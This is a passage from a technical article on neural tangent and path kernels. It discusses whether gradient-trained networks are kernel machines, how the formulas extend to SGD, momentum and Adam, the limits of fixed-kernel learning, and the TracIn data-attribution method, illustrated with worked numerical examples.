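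The exact path kernel takes far more storage and computation than ordinary training because it needs the weights from every step and a separate gradient for every training example and output. Ordinary training can discard old weights and needs only the sum of the examples' gradients. With MNIST's 60,000 training images and ten outputs, the kernel needs 600,000 gradients per step. Each test image adds another 2,000 per step if we use 200 integration points. Saving a model with a billion four-byte weights takes 4 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes.

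Bell and colleagues do not report how many weights their networks had, but they describe the method as tractable for small convolutional vision models. In *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, Bell (2024) applies a later variant to further image data, including the small colour photographs in CIFAR. Bell uses it to analyse the gradients, for instance to recognize inputs unlike the training data.

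### Random batches and the expected output

The exact path kernel describes a single training run. With mini-batches, a different random order of the data would have produced different weights and contributions. In March 2026, Guo and colleagues derived a formula for the average output over all random choices of batches. They define L as the average loss over the N training examples, so a batch's gradient equals ∇L on average.

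They begin with a known approximation of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by a continuous random process Z:

dZ = −∇L(Z) dt + √ε Σ(Z)^½ dW.

The first term is gradient flow. The second adds random noise, where W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and Σ is the covariance of the batch gradient, which describes how much the gradient varies from batch to batch and in which directions. Z is a "weak" approximation of SGD, which means that averages of smooth functions over many runs of SGD and over many runs of Z differ by at most a constant times ε. It does not reproduce the weights of any particular run.

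Applying the chain rule for random processes to the output at x gives

E[f(x)] = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ E[∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt] + O(ε),

where E is the average over runs, and the loss derivatives and kernels use the weights Z. The formula has the same form as the integral identity, with an error that shrinks in proportion to the learning rate.

The derivation also shows why the result holds only on average. The output of a single run contains a random term proportional to √ε, which averages to zero over many runs. When ε is small, this term is typically much larger than the formula's error, which is of order ε. At ε = 0.01, for example, √ε is ten times ε.

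For example, let f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0, and take two training examples, both at x = 1, with targets 1 and −1. With squared error ½(f − y)² and a batch size of one, the first step moves w to either ε or −ε. The formula correctly gives an expected output of 0 at x = 1, because the two examples' contributions cancel. But the output of any individual run after this step is either ε or −ε, and only one of the two examples contributed to it.

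In a second paper, from June 2026, Guo and colleagues measured how far individual runs stray from the average. They used a classification problem with 800 training points in two interlocking crescents, and trained a tanh network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons for 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. For each batch size, they made 20 runs from the same starting weights and varied only the sampling of the batches. The spread of the final outputs fell steadily as the batch size rose from 4 to 800, the full dataset. The spread was largest near the boundary between the classes.

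They also proved a bound on the spread, but it is too loose to explain this experiment. It contains a factor of about √(e^(2κT)/κ), where κ is at least as large as a bound on the curvature of the loss. In these runs T is 150, so even with κ = 1 the factor would be about 10⁶⁵. The measurements give much better evidence than the bound does that larger batches make a single run more typical.

### Momentum, RMSprop and Adam

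With momentum, each update keeps a fraction β of the previous one, so a gradient goes on moving the weights after the step that produced it. In the formula by Guo and colleagues, the output at time t therefore changes because of training gradients from all earlier times s:

−(1/N) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵗ e^(−μ(t−s)) ℓ′ᵢ(s) ∇fₜ(x) · ∇fₛ(xᵢ) ds, with μ = (1 − β)/ε.

The subscripts give the time at which we evaluate each gradient. The similarity is now between the test point's gradient at the current weights and the training example's gradient at older weights. For β = 0.9, the exponential factor falls to about a third after ten steps, so most of the effect comes from fairly recent gradients. The error is again of order ε.

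RMSprop gives each weight its own step size. It keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides the update by the square root of that average plus a small constant. These divisors form a diagonal matrix P, the preconditioner, and the tangent kernel becomes

∇f(x)ᵀ P⁻¹ ∇f(xᵢ).

(The printed theorem omits the square root from P, although the proof starts with it.) The larger a weight's past gradients, the less it counts in this dot product. The dot product is still a valid kernel at any one moment because all the divisors are positive.

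The preconditioner can reverse the sign of a similarity. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradient (1, 3) at the test point and (1, −1) at a training example. The ordinary dot product is −2, so a gradient step that raises the output on the training example lowers it at the test point. If the preconditioner divides the two components by 1 and 10, the dot product becomes 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and a preconditioned step that raises the training output also raises the test output. A sum of plain tangent kernels can therefore misdescribe an RMSprop run by more than a constant factor.

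Each training example also affects P through its gradients, and P changes the size of every other example's contribution. The formula treats P as given, so it attributes none of this indirect influence to the example that caused it.

Adam, which combines momentum with a preconditioner, has a similar formula but a weaker guarantee, with an error of order √ε instead of ε. At ε = 0.001, √ε is about 0.03, though the actual error also depends on an unknown constant. The error is larger because Adam averages noisy gradients and then uses that average to update the weights.

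The theorem for Adam also restricts the momentum setting β₁. Guo and colleagues assume that (1 − β₁)/ε grows more slowly than 1/ε as the learning rate goes to zero, which requires β₁ to approach 1. They note that people normally keep β₁ at a constant such as 0.9. The ratio then grows at the same rate as 1/ε, so strictly speaking the usual setting falls outside the assumption.

All four theorems require the loss to have three continuous derivatives with respect to the weights, and neither the loss nor its derivatives may grow too fast. This excludes ReLU networks and the absolute-error loss. A ReLU network is smooth as long as no neuron switches on or off, but SGD may cross such boundaries many times during training, and Guo and colleagues leave that case to future work. Their image classification experiments use ReLU networks, but they show how the tangent kernel changes during training and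 do not test the formulas for the expected output.

### Curvature and batch noise

The formulas from March ignore effects proportional to the learning rate. In their June paper, Guo and colleagues calculate these effects and leave an error of order ε². For full-batch gradient descent, they start from a standard result in numerical analysis. Gradient descent with a finite step stays closer to a slightly altered flow than to gradient flow itself:

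dw/dt = −∇L − (ε/2) H ∇L.

H is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights.

We can check this on the model f(x) = wx from the previous section, trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, where H is 1. By time T = 1, gradient flow brings w to 0.632, ten steps of 0.1 bring it to 0.651, and the altered flow brings it to 0.650. Using twenty steps of 0.05 instead cuts the error of gradient flow to about half, from 0.019 to 0.009, and the error of the altered flow to about a quarter, from 0.0013 to 0.0003.

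Following the output at x along the altered flow gives a formula with one new term:

f(x) = f₀(x) − (1/N) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt − (ε/2N) Σᵢ ∫₀ᵀ ℓ′ᵢ(t) ∇f(x)ᵀ H ∇f(xᵢ) dt + O(ε²).

The new term is also a sum over training examples, but its similarity gives more weight to directions in which the loss curves strongly. Guo and colleagues call this similarity a curvature-induced kernel. It is symmetric, but it need not be positive semi-definite, because the loss of a neural network can curve downwards in some directions during training.

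The integral needs a correction because the training steps do not follow gradient flow, and this correction depends on the curvature of the loss. The discrete sum uses the weights that training visited, so it has an error only if the output at the test point curves between them. In the model f(x) = wx, the output is linear in w, so the discrete sum is exact, but the integral still needs its correction.

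The expansion is reliable only when the correction is small. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the new term changes the speed of the flow by a fraction ελ/2. The classical condition for a steadily falling loss is ελ < 2, and at that limit the correction is as large as the term it corrects. Neural networks often train beyond this limit, where a second-order formula may describe the run poorly. The exact path kernel still applies there because it doesn't assume small steps.

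Guo and colleagues tested the order of the error on a small regression problem. They trained a tanh network with eight hidden neurons to fit sin(2x) + 0.4 sin(x) from 20 points between −2 and 2, using full-batch gradient descent up to T = 2. The five learning rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.005, giving runs of 20 to 400 steps. They then computed the integrals along the recorded weights and compared the result with the actual change in output.

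With only the path-kernel term, the average error was proportional to the learning rate ε. Adding the curvature term made it proportional to ε², so reducing ε tenfold reduced the error about a hundredfold. The same scaling held at test points outside the range of the training data, as far out as x = −3.5 and x = 3, although the errors there were larger. This is good evidence that the derivation is right, but it doesn't show how small ε must be in a large network before the correction becomes useful.

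For SGD, the expected output gains another term, from batch noise:

(ε/2) E[∫₀ᵀ tr(∇²f(x) Σ) dt],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise can change the average output even when it pushes the weights equally often in opposite directions. If the output is w², for example, and noise moves w from 1 to 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the average output becomes 1.01. The size of the term depends on how strongly the output at x curves and how much the batch gradients vary. Their covariance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the batch size and vanishes when the batch is the full dataset. Unlike the other terms, this one does not have the form of a loss derivative times a similarity between the test point and a training example.

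The results for SGD were less clear. Guo and colleagues made 20 runs at each of five learning rates from 1 down to 0.05 and measured the error at a single test point, x = 1.2. The median error grew roughly in proportion to ε without the two corrections and roughly as ε² with them, though the corrected errors varied visibly between runs.

They also trained a network on 500 MNIST images to study a related effect of curvature. At each step they drew ten candidate batches and picked the one that would lead to the largest or the smallest curvature of the loss. Always picking the largest made the loss more sensitive to small random changes in the weights than ordinary SGD did. This supports the idea that curvature along the path affects how stable a trained network is, but the experiment did not test the output formula on MNIST.

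## Is the result a kernel machine? Arguments about coefficients, kernels and learned features

Everyone in this dispute accepts the integral identity. They disagree about whether it makes a trained network a kernel machine, and about what would follow if it did.

### Coefficients that depend on the test point

The coefficients and b in Domingos's formula vary with the test point x, which the standard definition of a kernel machine does not allow. Domingos replies that the coefficients depend on x only through kernels.

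That is true, but computing one coefficient requires the tangent kernels from every moment of training, whereas a kernel machine uses a single similarity per example. In the worked example with three weights, the path kernel between the training example x₁ and a test point (p, q) is 1.125p + 0.25q, and x₁ contributes 0.8125p + 0.125q to the output there. The test points (1, 0) and (0, 4.5) both have a path kernel of 1.125 with x₁, but x₁ contributes 0.8125 at the first and 0.5625 at the second, so no constant coefficient can produce both contributions.

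Incudini, Grossi and colleagues (2022), in *The Quantum Path Kernel*, write the coefficients as αᵢ(x) and the bias as α₀(x) to make their dependence on x explicit. Courtois and colleagues find this dependence difficult to interpret. They prefer to stop at the integral identity, before dividing by the path kernel, and so claim only that the output's rate of change is a kernel machine. Bell and colleagues describe the finite-step version as an ensemble of kernel machines, one for each training step. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 steps, the ensemble has ten million coefficients, none of which depends on x.

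Joining the gradients from all the training steps gives one long feature vector for each input. The dot product of two such vectors, times the learning rate, is the path kernel. The discrete sum is linear in this long vector, and its weights in the block for step s are −ε Σ ℓ′ᵢ(s) ∇fₛ(xᵢ). In a kernel machine, the whole weight vector must be a linear combination of the training examples' long feature vectors, so each example must have the same coefficient in every block. This generally fails because the loss derivatives change from step to step. The trained model is linear in the path kernel's features, which is a weaker property than being a kernel machine over the training examples.

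The bias, which is the untrained model's output, is easier to deal with. Bell and colleagues make it constant by starting all the weights of the last layer at zero, so a classifier with ten classes initially gives every class a log-probability of −ln 10 on every input. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) instead includes the untrained model's output as an additional feature in its definition of the tangent kernel.

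### Keeping only the sign outside the kernel

Domingos's own way of making the coefficients constant is to put the loss derivative into the kernel, which makes the kernel asymmetric. Chen and colleagues put only its size there and leave its sign outside. They consider networks with a linear output layer, and add to the loss a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of that layer's weights. Since the output is linear in these weights, the penalty pulls the output at every x towards zero at the rate λf(x):

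df(x)/dt = −λf(x) − Σ ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ).

The solution of this equation is

f(x) = e^(−λT) f₀(x) − Σ ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λ(T−t)) ℓ′ᵢ(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt.

The penalty gradually shrinks the contributions of the untrained model and of earlier training, so early training counts for less than late training. With λ = 0.1 and T = 50, less than 1% of the untrained model's output remains. If each loss derivative never changes sign during training, Chen and colleagues take that sign out of the integral, reverse it and call it aᵢ, leaving the size |ℓ′ᵢ(t)| inside with the tangent kernel.

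For the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−yf)), with labels y of +1 or −1, the loss derivative is −y/(1 + e^(yf)). Its sign is always −y, so each example's coefficient is its label. With squared error, the sign can change during training. In the linear regression from the first section, the second example's residual was 0 at the start and 0.5 one step later. A coefficient taken from the sign at the start would be zero, even though the example affected the final weights.

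Even when the signs stay constant, the new kernel is usually not symmetric. Suppose the tangent kernel between examples A and B is always 1, there is no penalty, and the absolute loss derivatives of A and B sum to 3 and 0.5 respectively over the run. The similarity of A and B is then 3 if A is the training example in the formula and 0.5 if B is. The new kernel is also undefined if an unlabelled test point takes the training example's place.

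Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their kernel is valid only while the size of the loss derivative is constant. One example they give is early training with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yf). If the network's output starts at zero everywhere, the loss derivative is −y for every example until the first one reaches yf = 1. Bell and colleagues' main objection to this repair is the asymmetry. It matters because Chen and colleagues want to bound a trained network's error on new data by using known bounds for kernel machines, which rely on the kernel being a dot product. These bounds also normally assume that the choice of kernel doesn't depend on the training labels, but the path kernel does depend on them.

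### Log-probabilities as outputs

Bell and colleagues keep the loss derivative constant during training by treating the final log-softmax, which converts a classifier's scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The cross-entropy loss of an example is minus the log-probability of its correct class, so its derivative with respect to the network's outputs is −1 for that class and 0 for the others at every step.

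The change now appears in the gradient of the log-probability. In a two-class classifier with score z, an example's correct class has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the gradient of ln p is (1 − p)∇z. The table below compares three choices of output for the same network and loss.

| Output | Loss derivative | Gradient of the output | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score z | −(1 − p) | ∇z | −(1 − p)∇z |
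| Probability p | −1/p | p(1 − p)∇z | −(1 − p)∇z |
| Log-probability ln p | −1 | (1 − p)∇z | −(1 − p)∇z |

An example's contribution to the weight update is the product of its loss derivative and its feature vector, and this product is the same whichever quantity we call the output. The residual 1 − p is part of the loss derivative if the output is the score, and part of the feature vector if the output is the log-probability. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.01, so with the log-probability as output, a well-learned example has a feature vector close to zero. With more than two classes, the gradient of ln p for class c is ∇z_c − Σ pₖ∇zₖ, which also depends on the current probabilities.

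The repair does achieve something. The test point now has a factor of the same kind, and we can compute it for any class without knowing the right one. Let the kernel compare pairs of an input and a class. Under gradient flow, the log-probability of class c at x is then a constant plus

Σ ∫₀ᵀ ∇ln p_c(x) · ∇ln p_yᵢ(xᵢ) dt,

where yᵢ is the correct class of example i. The integral is symmetric and positive semi-definite, and every training example has the coefficient 1. By the standard definition this is a kernel machine, at least once training is over and the path is known.

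But training has not set any of the kernel machine's coefficients. An example that the network got right at once and one that was hard to fit both have the coefficient 1, and all the differences between them are in the kernel. Bell and colleagues write that the kernel holds nearly all the information the network uses. They also admit that the reduction fails if we count the log-softmax as part of the loss, and that they have no equivalent for squared error. So whether a trained network is a single kernel machine depends on where we draw the line between model and loss, even though its weights and predictions stay the same.

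Finite steps introduce another asymmetry, because the exact path kernel updates the test point's gradient along each step but holds the training gradients fixed. To get a symmetric function, Bell and colleagues make a training copy and a test copy of every possible input, with different feature vectors. The training copy always uses the gradient at the start of the step, while the test copy uses the gradient at each point along it.

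In the three-weight example, x₁ then has three different similarities to itself in the second step: 1.25 between two training copies, 1.375 between a training copy and a test copy, and about 1.53 between two test copies. The prediction is exact only if we treat x₁ as a test copy whenever we predict its output. As the steps get smaller, the three values converge, and the distinction between training and test copies stops mattering.

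The device is mathematically valid, but it applies very broadly. It turns any dot product between a list of numbers computed from the test point and another computed from the training example into a valid kernel, by using those lists as the features of the two copies. Domingos's loss-weighted path kernel would become valid this way for every differentiable loss, without needing log-probabilities. The advantage of Bell and colleagues' kernel is that its two copies agree in the limit of small steps, while those of the loss-weighted kernel don't. Bell's later work keeps the exact sum over steps but no longer relies on reducing it to a single kernel.

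### Any function is a kernel machine

Suppose that one of these repairs succeeds completely. It would still tell us little about how the network behaves on new data, because any function f at all is a kernel machine for some kernel. Take

K(x, x′) = f(x) f(x′).

The kernel K(x, x′) = f(x)f(x′) is symmetric and positive semi-definite, with the single number f(x) as the feature vector of x. If f(x₁) is not zero for some training example x₁, then f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) with the constant coefficient a₁ = 1/f(x₁). This holds whether f is a good classifier, a table of memorized answers or random noise.

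Malach and colleagues make the same point about learning. A kernel whose only feature is a good predictor learns one particular problem trivially, because the kernel already contains the answer. They therefore define a learning problem as a family of possible data distributions, and require the kernel to work for every member of the family. Kernel methods have guarantees under this definition. Let B be a bound on the length of the weight vector times the length of the longest feature vector. The number of examples needed to get within an error of ε of the best such predictor is then at most of order B²/ε². The kernel f(x)f(x′) needs very few examples by this formula, but writing it down requires already knowing f.

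The path kernel is less blatant because it comes from gradients, and we don't insert f by hand. But the gradients at the end of training still contain the trained function. In a network with a linear output layer, f(x) = v · h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations in the last hidden layer. The gradient with respect to v is h(x), so f is a linear function of its own gradient features whatever the network has learned.

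If the same network is trained twice, once with correct labels and once with shuffled labels, and is large enough to fit both datasets, it will classify new inputs well after the first run and no better than chance after the second. The integral identity has the same form for both runs, so the difference must lie in the two kernels, for instance in how far each moved from its starting value, or in whether it gives high similarity to inputs that really belong together.

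### A kernel learned from the labels

Domingos concludes that deep networks rely on predefined features, as other kernel machines do. But his own definition allows kernels to be "predefined or learned", so showing that a network is a kernel machine doesn't show that it has learned no representation.

The path kernel depends on the labels. In the three-weight example, the first step raised the tangent kernel between x₁ and the test point (0, 1) from 0 to 0.5. If we change only the target of x₁, from 1 to −1, the first step instead lowers the kernel to −0.5, making the two inputs opposite rather than similar.

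After two steps, the output at (0, 1) has risen by the same amount with either target, because reversing the target changes the sign of both the similarity and the loss derivative. A fixed kernel could not do this under gradient descent on squared error from the same start, where the output on x₁ is zero. It would make the change at (0, 1) proportional to the target, so reversing the target would turn a rise into a fall.

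Incudini and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion to Domingos. They regard each tangent kernel along the path as a new representation of the data, adapted from the previous one, and the path kernel as an average over all of them. They also note that, because the path depends on the training data, it isn't immediately obvious that the path kernel is a valid kernel, and they prove that it is. The kernel remains valid once training has finished and the path is known, but its dependence on the data matters when it is treated as if it had been fixed before the data were seen.

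They tried the idea on quantum neural networks, which are quantum circuits with adjustable rotation angles. Each input has two coordinates, each +1 or −1 plus some noise, and the label is the product of the two signs. They simulated and trained circuits with 1 to 20 layers, computed a path kernel and a tangent kernel from each circuit, and used each kernel in a support vector machine. Each resulting predictor is a kernel machine in the strict sense, with constant coefficients, although its kernel comes from a model already trained on the labels. On the least noisy data, the path kernel classified test points better than the tangent kernel, and its advantage grew with depth. At high noise, the two performed about equally on test points. Each dataset had only 32 points, split between training and testing, and they ran only three repetitions, so this is slight evidence that the path kernel captures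 useful information from training.

Domingos's view of representations is close to the truth in one setting, the infinite-width limit with a constant tangent kernel. The LessWrong post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* explains that so many neurons contribute to the output in this limit that a negligible change in each is enough to change the output a lot. A neuron that detects cars would therefore have to exist already in the random starting network. A commenter objected that combinations of many neurons can still change noticeably, and that training on one task could give the network a better starting point for another. The post's author accepted both points but argued that this is the weakest possible kind of transfer. Training on one task that involves eyes would help with another only if eyes were related to the output in the same way in both.

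In a network of finite width, the hidden neurons can change during training. Their activations are among the network's gradient features, because the gradient of the output with respect to the output weights is the list of hidden activations, h(x). If a hidden neuron learns to detect cars, the tangent kernel gains a car detector as one of its features. Learned hidden representations are therefore part of the gradients, although Domingos treats prediction from gradients as an alternative to representation learning.

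### Problems that no fixed kernel can learn

Several groups have proved that a kernel method with features fixed in advance cannot always learn what a trained network learns, so a trained network is not always just a kernel machine with predefined features. In most of the earlier examples that Malach and colleagues survey, the kernel method does worse than the network but still much better than guessing. They construct problems where it does hardly better than guessing.

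The inputs are strings of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k particular bits. The learner isn't given the positions of these bits. Most inputs are uniformly random, but a fraction α comes from a biased source in which each bit is +1 with probability 3/4. The error is the average of ½(f − y)², where f is the prediction and y is the label, so a model that always predicts 0 has an error of 0.5.

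The model has one weight θᵢ per bit, and all the weights start at zero. Near zero, its output is approximately 2θ · x. When some of the weights reach 3/n and the rest stay below 2/n, it outputs the product of the bits with the large weights. Malach and colleagues show how to build this as a neural network in which many of the connections have fixed weights. One step of gradient descent is enough to learn the problem:

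1. At the start the output is 0, so the gradient for θᵢ depends on the average of y times xᵢ.
2. On the uniformly random inputs, this average is zero for every bit.
3. On the biased inputs, it is not. Over the whole distribution it comes to α/2^(k−1) for the k relevant bits and α/2^(k+1) for the others, four times less.
4. With a learning rate of 2^k/(αn), the relevant weights become 4/n and the others 1/n.
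5. The model now outputs the product of exactly the right bits, and its error is zero.

The step still works if errors in estimating the gradient shift each weight by up to 1/n.

Now take any kernel with p features, chosen without knowing the relevant bits. Malach and colleagues prove that for at least one choice of these bits, every predictor based on the kernel has an error of at least

½ − α/2 − p/(2M),

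where M is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The reason is geometric. On uniformly random inputs, the products for different sets of bits are uncorrelated, so they behave like M perpendicular directions of length 1. A space with p dimensions can capture, on average, at most a fraction p/M of each one's squared length. The term α/2 allows for whatever the kernel might gain on the biased inputs.

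For n = 128 and k = 7, M is about 95 billion. If α = 0.1, a kernel with a million features can have an error of 0.45 or more, while the network reaches zero. Kernels with infinitely many features face a similar limit unless the predictor's weight vector is extremely long. Malach and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons on this problem, and it learned the product whenever the training data included some biased inputs, so success doesn't require their specially designed model.

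The theorem is consistent with the path-kernel formulas. As Malach and colleagues remark, the tangent kernel at the trained weights is good enough to match the network, but nobody could choose it without knowing the relevant bits. For the single large step, the discrete sum uses only the gradients at the start, so it predicts the linear function 2θ · x and misses the product. The exact path kernel gives the right output because it follows the test point's gradient along the step.

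These results bear on another of Domingos's proposals, that gradient descent is a form of boosting, which combines many weak predictors, each only a little better than guessing, into a strong one. Domingos suggests that the tangent kernel at each step supplies the weak predictor. Malach and colleagues prove that if the untrained model outputs zero everywhere and gradient descent succeeds, the tangent kernel at the start must be at least slightly better than guessing. If gradient descent moves at all, some small step must reduce the loss, and for small steps the model and its tangent kernel agree. The advantage over guessing may be tiny, though. In the problem above, with α = 0.1 and k = 7, their bounds put it between 0.0000006 and 0.05.

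If the untrained model's output is not zero, the initial tangent kernel may have no advantage. In the second construction, the label is again the product of a hidden set of bits, but the set can now have any size from two upwards. A fraction α of the data consists of one repeated input with random labels. In this input the relevant bits, and no others, are +1, so the input identifies them even though its labels carry no information. The model starts with an output of −1 everywhere, so its first step moves the weights in the direction that raises the output, according to the average value of each bit. These averages reveal the relevant bits, and after one step the error is at most α.

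In this second problem, the error of the tangent kernel at the start stays at exactly 0.5. For the worst choice of bits, any other kernel chosen in advance can beat guessing by at most p/(2M), where M is now 2ⁿ − n − 1. With 50 bits and a million features, that margin is less than one part in a billion. So gradient descent can succeed without a useful weak predictor at the start, and the boosting picture needs at least the condition on the initial output.

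The theorems rule out the general claim that a fixed kernel can learn whatever a network trained by gradient descent can. But both problems are artificial, so how much a network gains from changing its features on photographs or text has to be measured experimentally.

The usual question about representation learning is whether training produces useful features that the model was not computing before. Here the gradient features at the start are the individual bits, and after one step the model computes a product of them. One could defend Domingos by saying that the network only selected this feature, since its architecture could already express the product of any set of bits. That is a fair description, but every learning algorithm selects in this sense from the functions its model can express.

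### Which of Domingos's conclusions survive

Domingos's claim that trained networks are kernel machines holds in the strict sense when the tangent kernel is constant. Chen and colleagues extend the equivalence in this case beyond squared error. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and their penalty on the last layer follows the same equation as a support vector machine that uses the tangent kernel, and both reach the same solution. For a network of finite width m, with a loss that meets their smoothness conditions, the outputs differ by at most order ln m/(λ√m), with a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the kernel. When the tangent kernel changes during training, cross-entropy training under gradient flow still gives a kernel machine for log-probabilities, but its kernel cannot be known before training. Other losses generally give a sum of kernel machines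 over time.

His description of the weights as a superposition of training gradients still holds, because it does not depend on the network being a kernel machine. His claim that architecture builds knowledge into the kernel also holds, though training data and labels shape the kernel too. His doubt about representation learning does not follow from the theorem, and it is false as a general claim about networks trained by gradient descent.

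Domingos also argues that the solution of every convex learning problem is a kernel machine, whichever algorithm finds it, because such a problem has only one solution and gradient descent must reach it. But convex problems can have many solutions. If f(x) = w · x and the only training example is (1, 1) with target 1, then w = (0.5, 0.5) and w = (1, 0) both fit perfectly. Gradient descent from zero finds (0.5, 0.5), which is a multiple of the example. An algorithm that returns (1, 0) has not produced a kernel machine with the dot product as its kernel, because (1, 0) is not a multiple of the example. For linear models, the conclusion holds when a penalty on the squared length of w makes the solution unique.

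The theorem does not establish the last claim, that every probabilistic model learned by gradient descent, including Bayesian networks, is a form of kernel density estimation. Kernel density estimation estimates a probability distribution by placing the same non-negative bump on every data point and averaging the bumps. The path-kernel formula also adds up contributions from data points, but a path kernel can be negative and can have a different shape around each training example, and the formula includes the untrained model's output.

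## From the formula to attribution scores: TracIn and the loss path kernel

The disputes about coefficients all concern formulas for a model's output. Applying the same calculation to the change in loss at a test point over training gives a formula with no such coefficients. Replacing the integral in that formula with a sum over training steps gives the attribution method TracIn.

### The identity for the loss

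Let z = (x, y) be a test point together with a label, and let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on it. Under gradient flow, the weights move with velocity −Σ ∇ℓ(zᵢ), where the sum runs over the training examples. By the chain rule, the loss at z changes at the rate

dℓ(z)/dt = −Σ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ).

Integrating over the training time gives

ℓ(z) at time T = ℓ₀(z) − Σ ∫₀ᵀ ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(zᵢ) dt,

where ℓ₀(z) is the untrained model's loss. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Generalization of Neural Networks through Loss Path Kernels*, call the integral the loss path kernel and prove that it is a valid kernel. It is symmetric because the test point and the training example enter it in the same way. Every training example has the coefficient −1, or −1/n if the loss is an average over n examples. The untrained model's loss still varies with z, so they call the result a "general" kernel machine. (Adam,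 Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, study a different object with a similar name, the covariance of the losses on two inputs under small random changes to one trained model's weights.)

Each integral is an attribution score. A positive score means the example lowered the loss at the test point, and a negative score means the example raised it. The scores add up to the total fall in loss, a property called completeness. The output identity is additive too, but its terms show only whether an example pushed the output up or down, not whether this improved the prediction. For a classifier with ten classes, the output identity also needs a ten-by-ten matrix for each pair of inputs at each moment, while the loss version needs one number.

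For cross-entropy, the loss is minus the log-probability of the labelled class, so this is the log-probability formula from the previous section with the sign reversed. The loss version also covers squared error, for which Bell and colleagues had no equivalent. But it doesn't turn the output into a kernel machine. With squared error, we can recover the output from two losses at the same input:

f(x) = ½ + (loss with target 0) − (loss with target 1).

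If we subtract the two loss formulas in this way, we get back the output identity, including the asymmetric loss-weighted path kernel.

The loss version has two costs, and both come from the test point's own loss derivative. Since ∇ℓ(z) = ℓ′(z) ∇f(x), the quantity under the integral is

ℓ′(z) ℓ′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ),

while the output identity has only the last two factors. To compute ℓ′(z), we need a label for the test point. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that it doesn't have to be the true one, so we can also ask which examples made a wrong answer more likely. The choice matters a great deal. If a two-class classifier gives the positive class a probability of 0.99, ℓ′(z) with respect to the classifier's score is −0.01 for a positive label and 0.99 for a negative one. Changing the label multiplies every training example's contribution at that moment by −99.

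The other drawback is that contributions shrink once the model is confident. Suppose training raises the score of the correct class from 4.6 to 9.2. The output doubles, but the loss falls only from about 0.01 to 0.0001, so the contributions of the training examples responsible add up to less than 0.01. At any one moment, ℓ′(z) is the same for all training examples, so it doesn't change how their contributions rank by size. Over a whole run, it gives more weight to examples that were active while the model still got the test point wrong.

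### TracIn, from exact credit to a first-order sum

The path kernel explains why TracIn works, but it did not inspire the method. Garima, Liu and colleagues introduced TracIn in February 2020, in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, and Domingos's paper appeared at the end of that year. (Later papers usually cite the method under Garima's surname, Pruthi.) Garima and colleagues took the idea from the fundamental theorem of calculus, which expresses the difference between a function's values at two points as the integral of its gradient along a path from one to the other.

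They begin with an idealized score, for training that uses one example per step. Whenever a step uses the training example z, we credit z with the amount by which that step lowered the loss at the test point z′:

TracInIdeal(z, z′) = Σ [ℓ(wₜ, z′) − ℓ(wₜ₊₁, z′)],

where the sum runs over the steps that used z. If we add up the scores of all training examples, every intermediate loss cancels, and what remains is the loss before training minus the loss after it. This is their completeness lemma, and it is exact for steps of any size.

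Completeness doesn't guarantee that the credit goes to the right example. With momentum, most of a step may come from earlier examples. If the current example still got all the credit for the step, the scores would add up to the same total.

The idealized score is impractical because it requires us to know the test points during training, or else to save the weights at every step. Garima and colleagues therefore replace the change in loss by its first-order approximation, which gives

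TracIn(z, z′) = Σ εₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z).

The TracIn score is the loss path kernel written as a sum over steps, restricted to the steps that used z. Completeness holds only approximately, because the loss at z′ curves between one setting of the weights and the next. For linear regression, the discrete sum for the output is exact but TracIn is not, since squared error is curved even when the model is linear. For example, suppose the model f(x) = wx starts at w = 0 and trains on the single example x = 1 with target 1, at a learning rate of 0.5. The first step lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a fall of 0.375, while TracIn gives a score of 0.5.

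Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on an MNIST network with three hidden layers and 240,000 weights. For 100 random test images, they compared the estimated and actual change in loss at every training step. The correlation was 0.978.

TracIn does much worse in the earlier example with three weights and two steps of 0.5. The scores of x₁ for its own loss add up to 0.656, which is impossible as a fall in loss because the loss started at 0.5. The true fall was 0.488. The estimates for the two steps are 0.5 and 0.156, and the true falls are 0.375 and 0.113, so both estimates are too large by a third or slightly more. A correlation can't detect this kind of error, because multiplying all the estimates by a positive constant leaves the correlation unchanged. The MNIST result shows that the estimates rise and fall with the true changes, but not that they add up to the right total. Smaller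 steps make the total more accurate. Using eight steps of 0.125 in the three-weight example reduces the excess from 0.168 to 0.030.

The idealized score is hard to apply to mini-batches because there is no obvious way to divide a change in loss among examples that moved the weights together. The first-order version is easy to divide because the gradient of a batch is the average of its b examples' gradients, so its dot product with the test gradient splits into b terms, one for each example. This split leaves out any effect that the examples have only in combination. In the earlier example with output uv, the first-order terms account for 2 of the total change of 3, and the remaining 1 comes from the two examples jointly.

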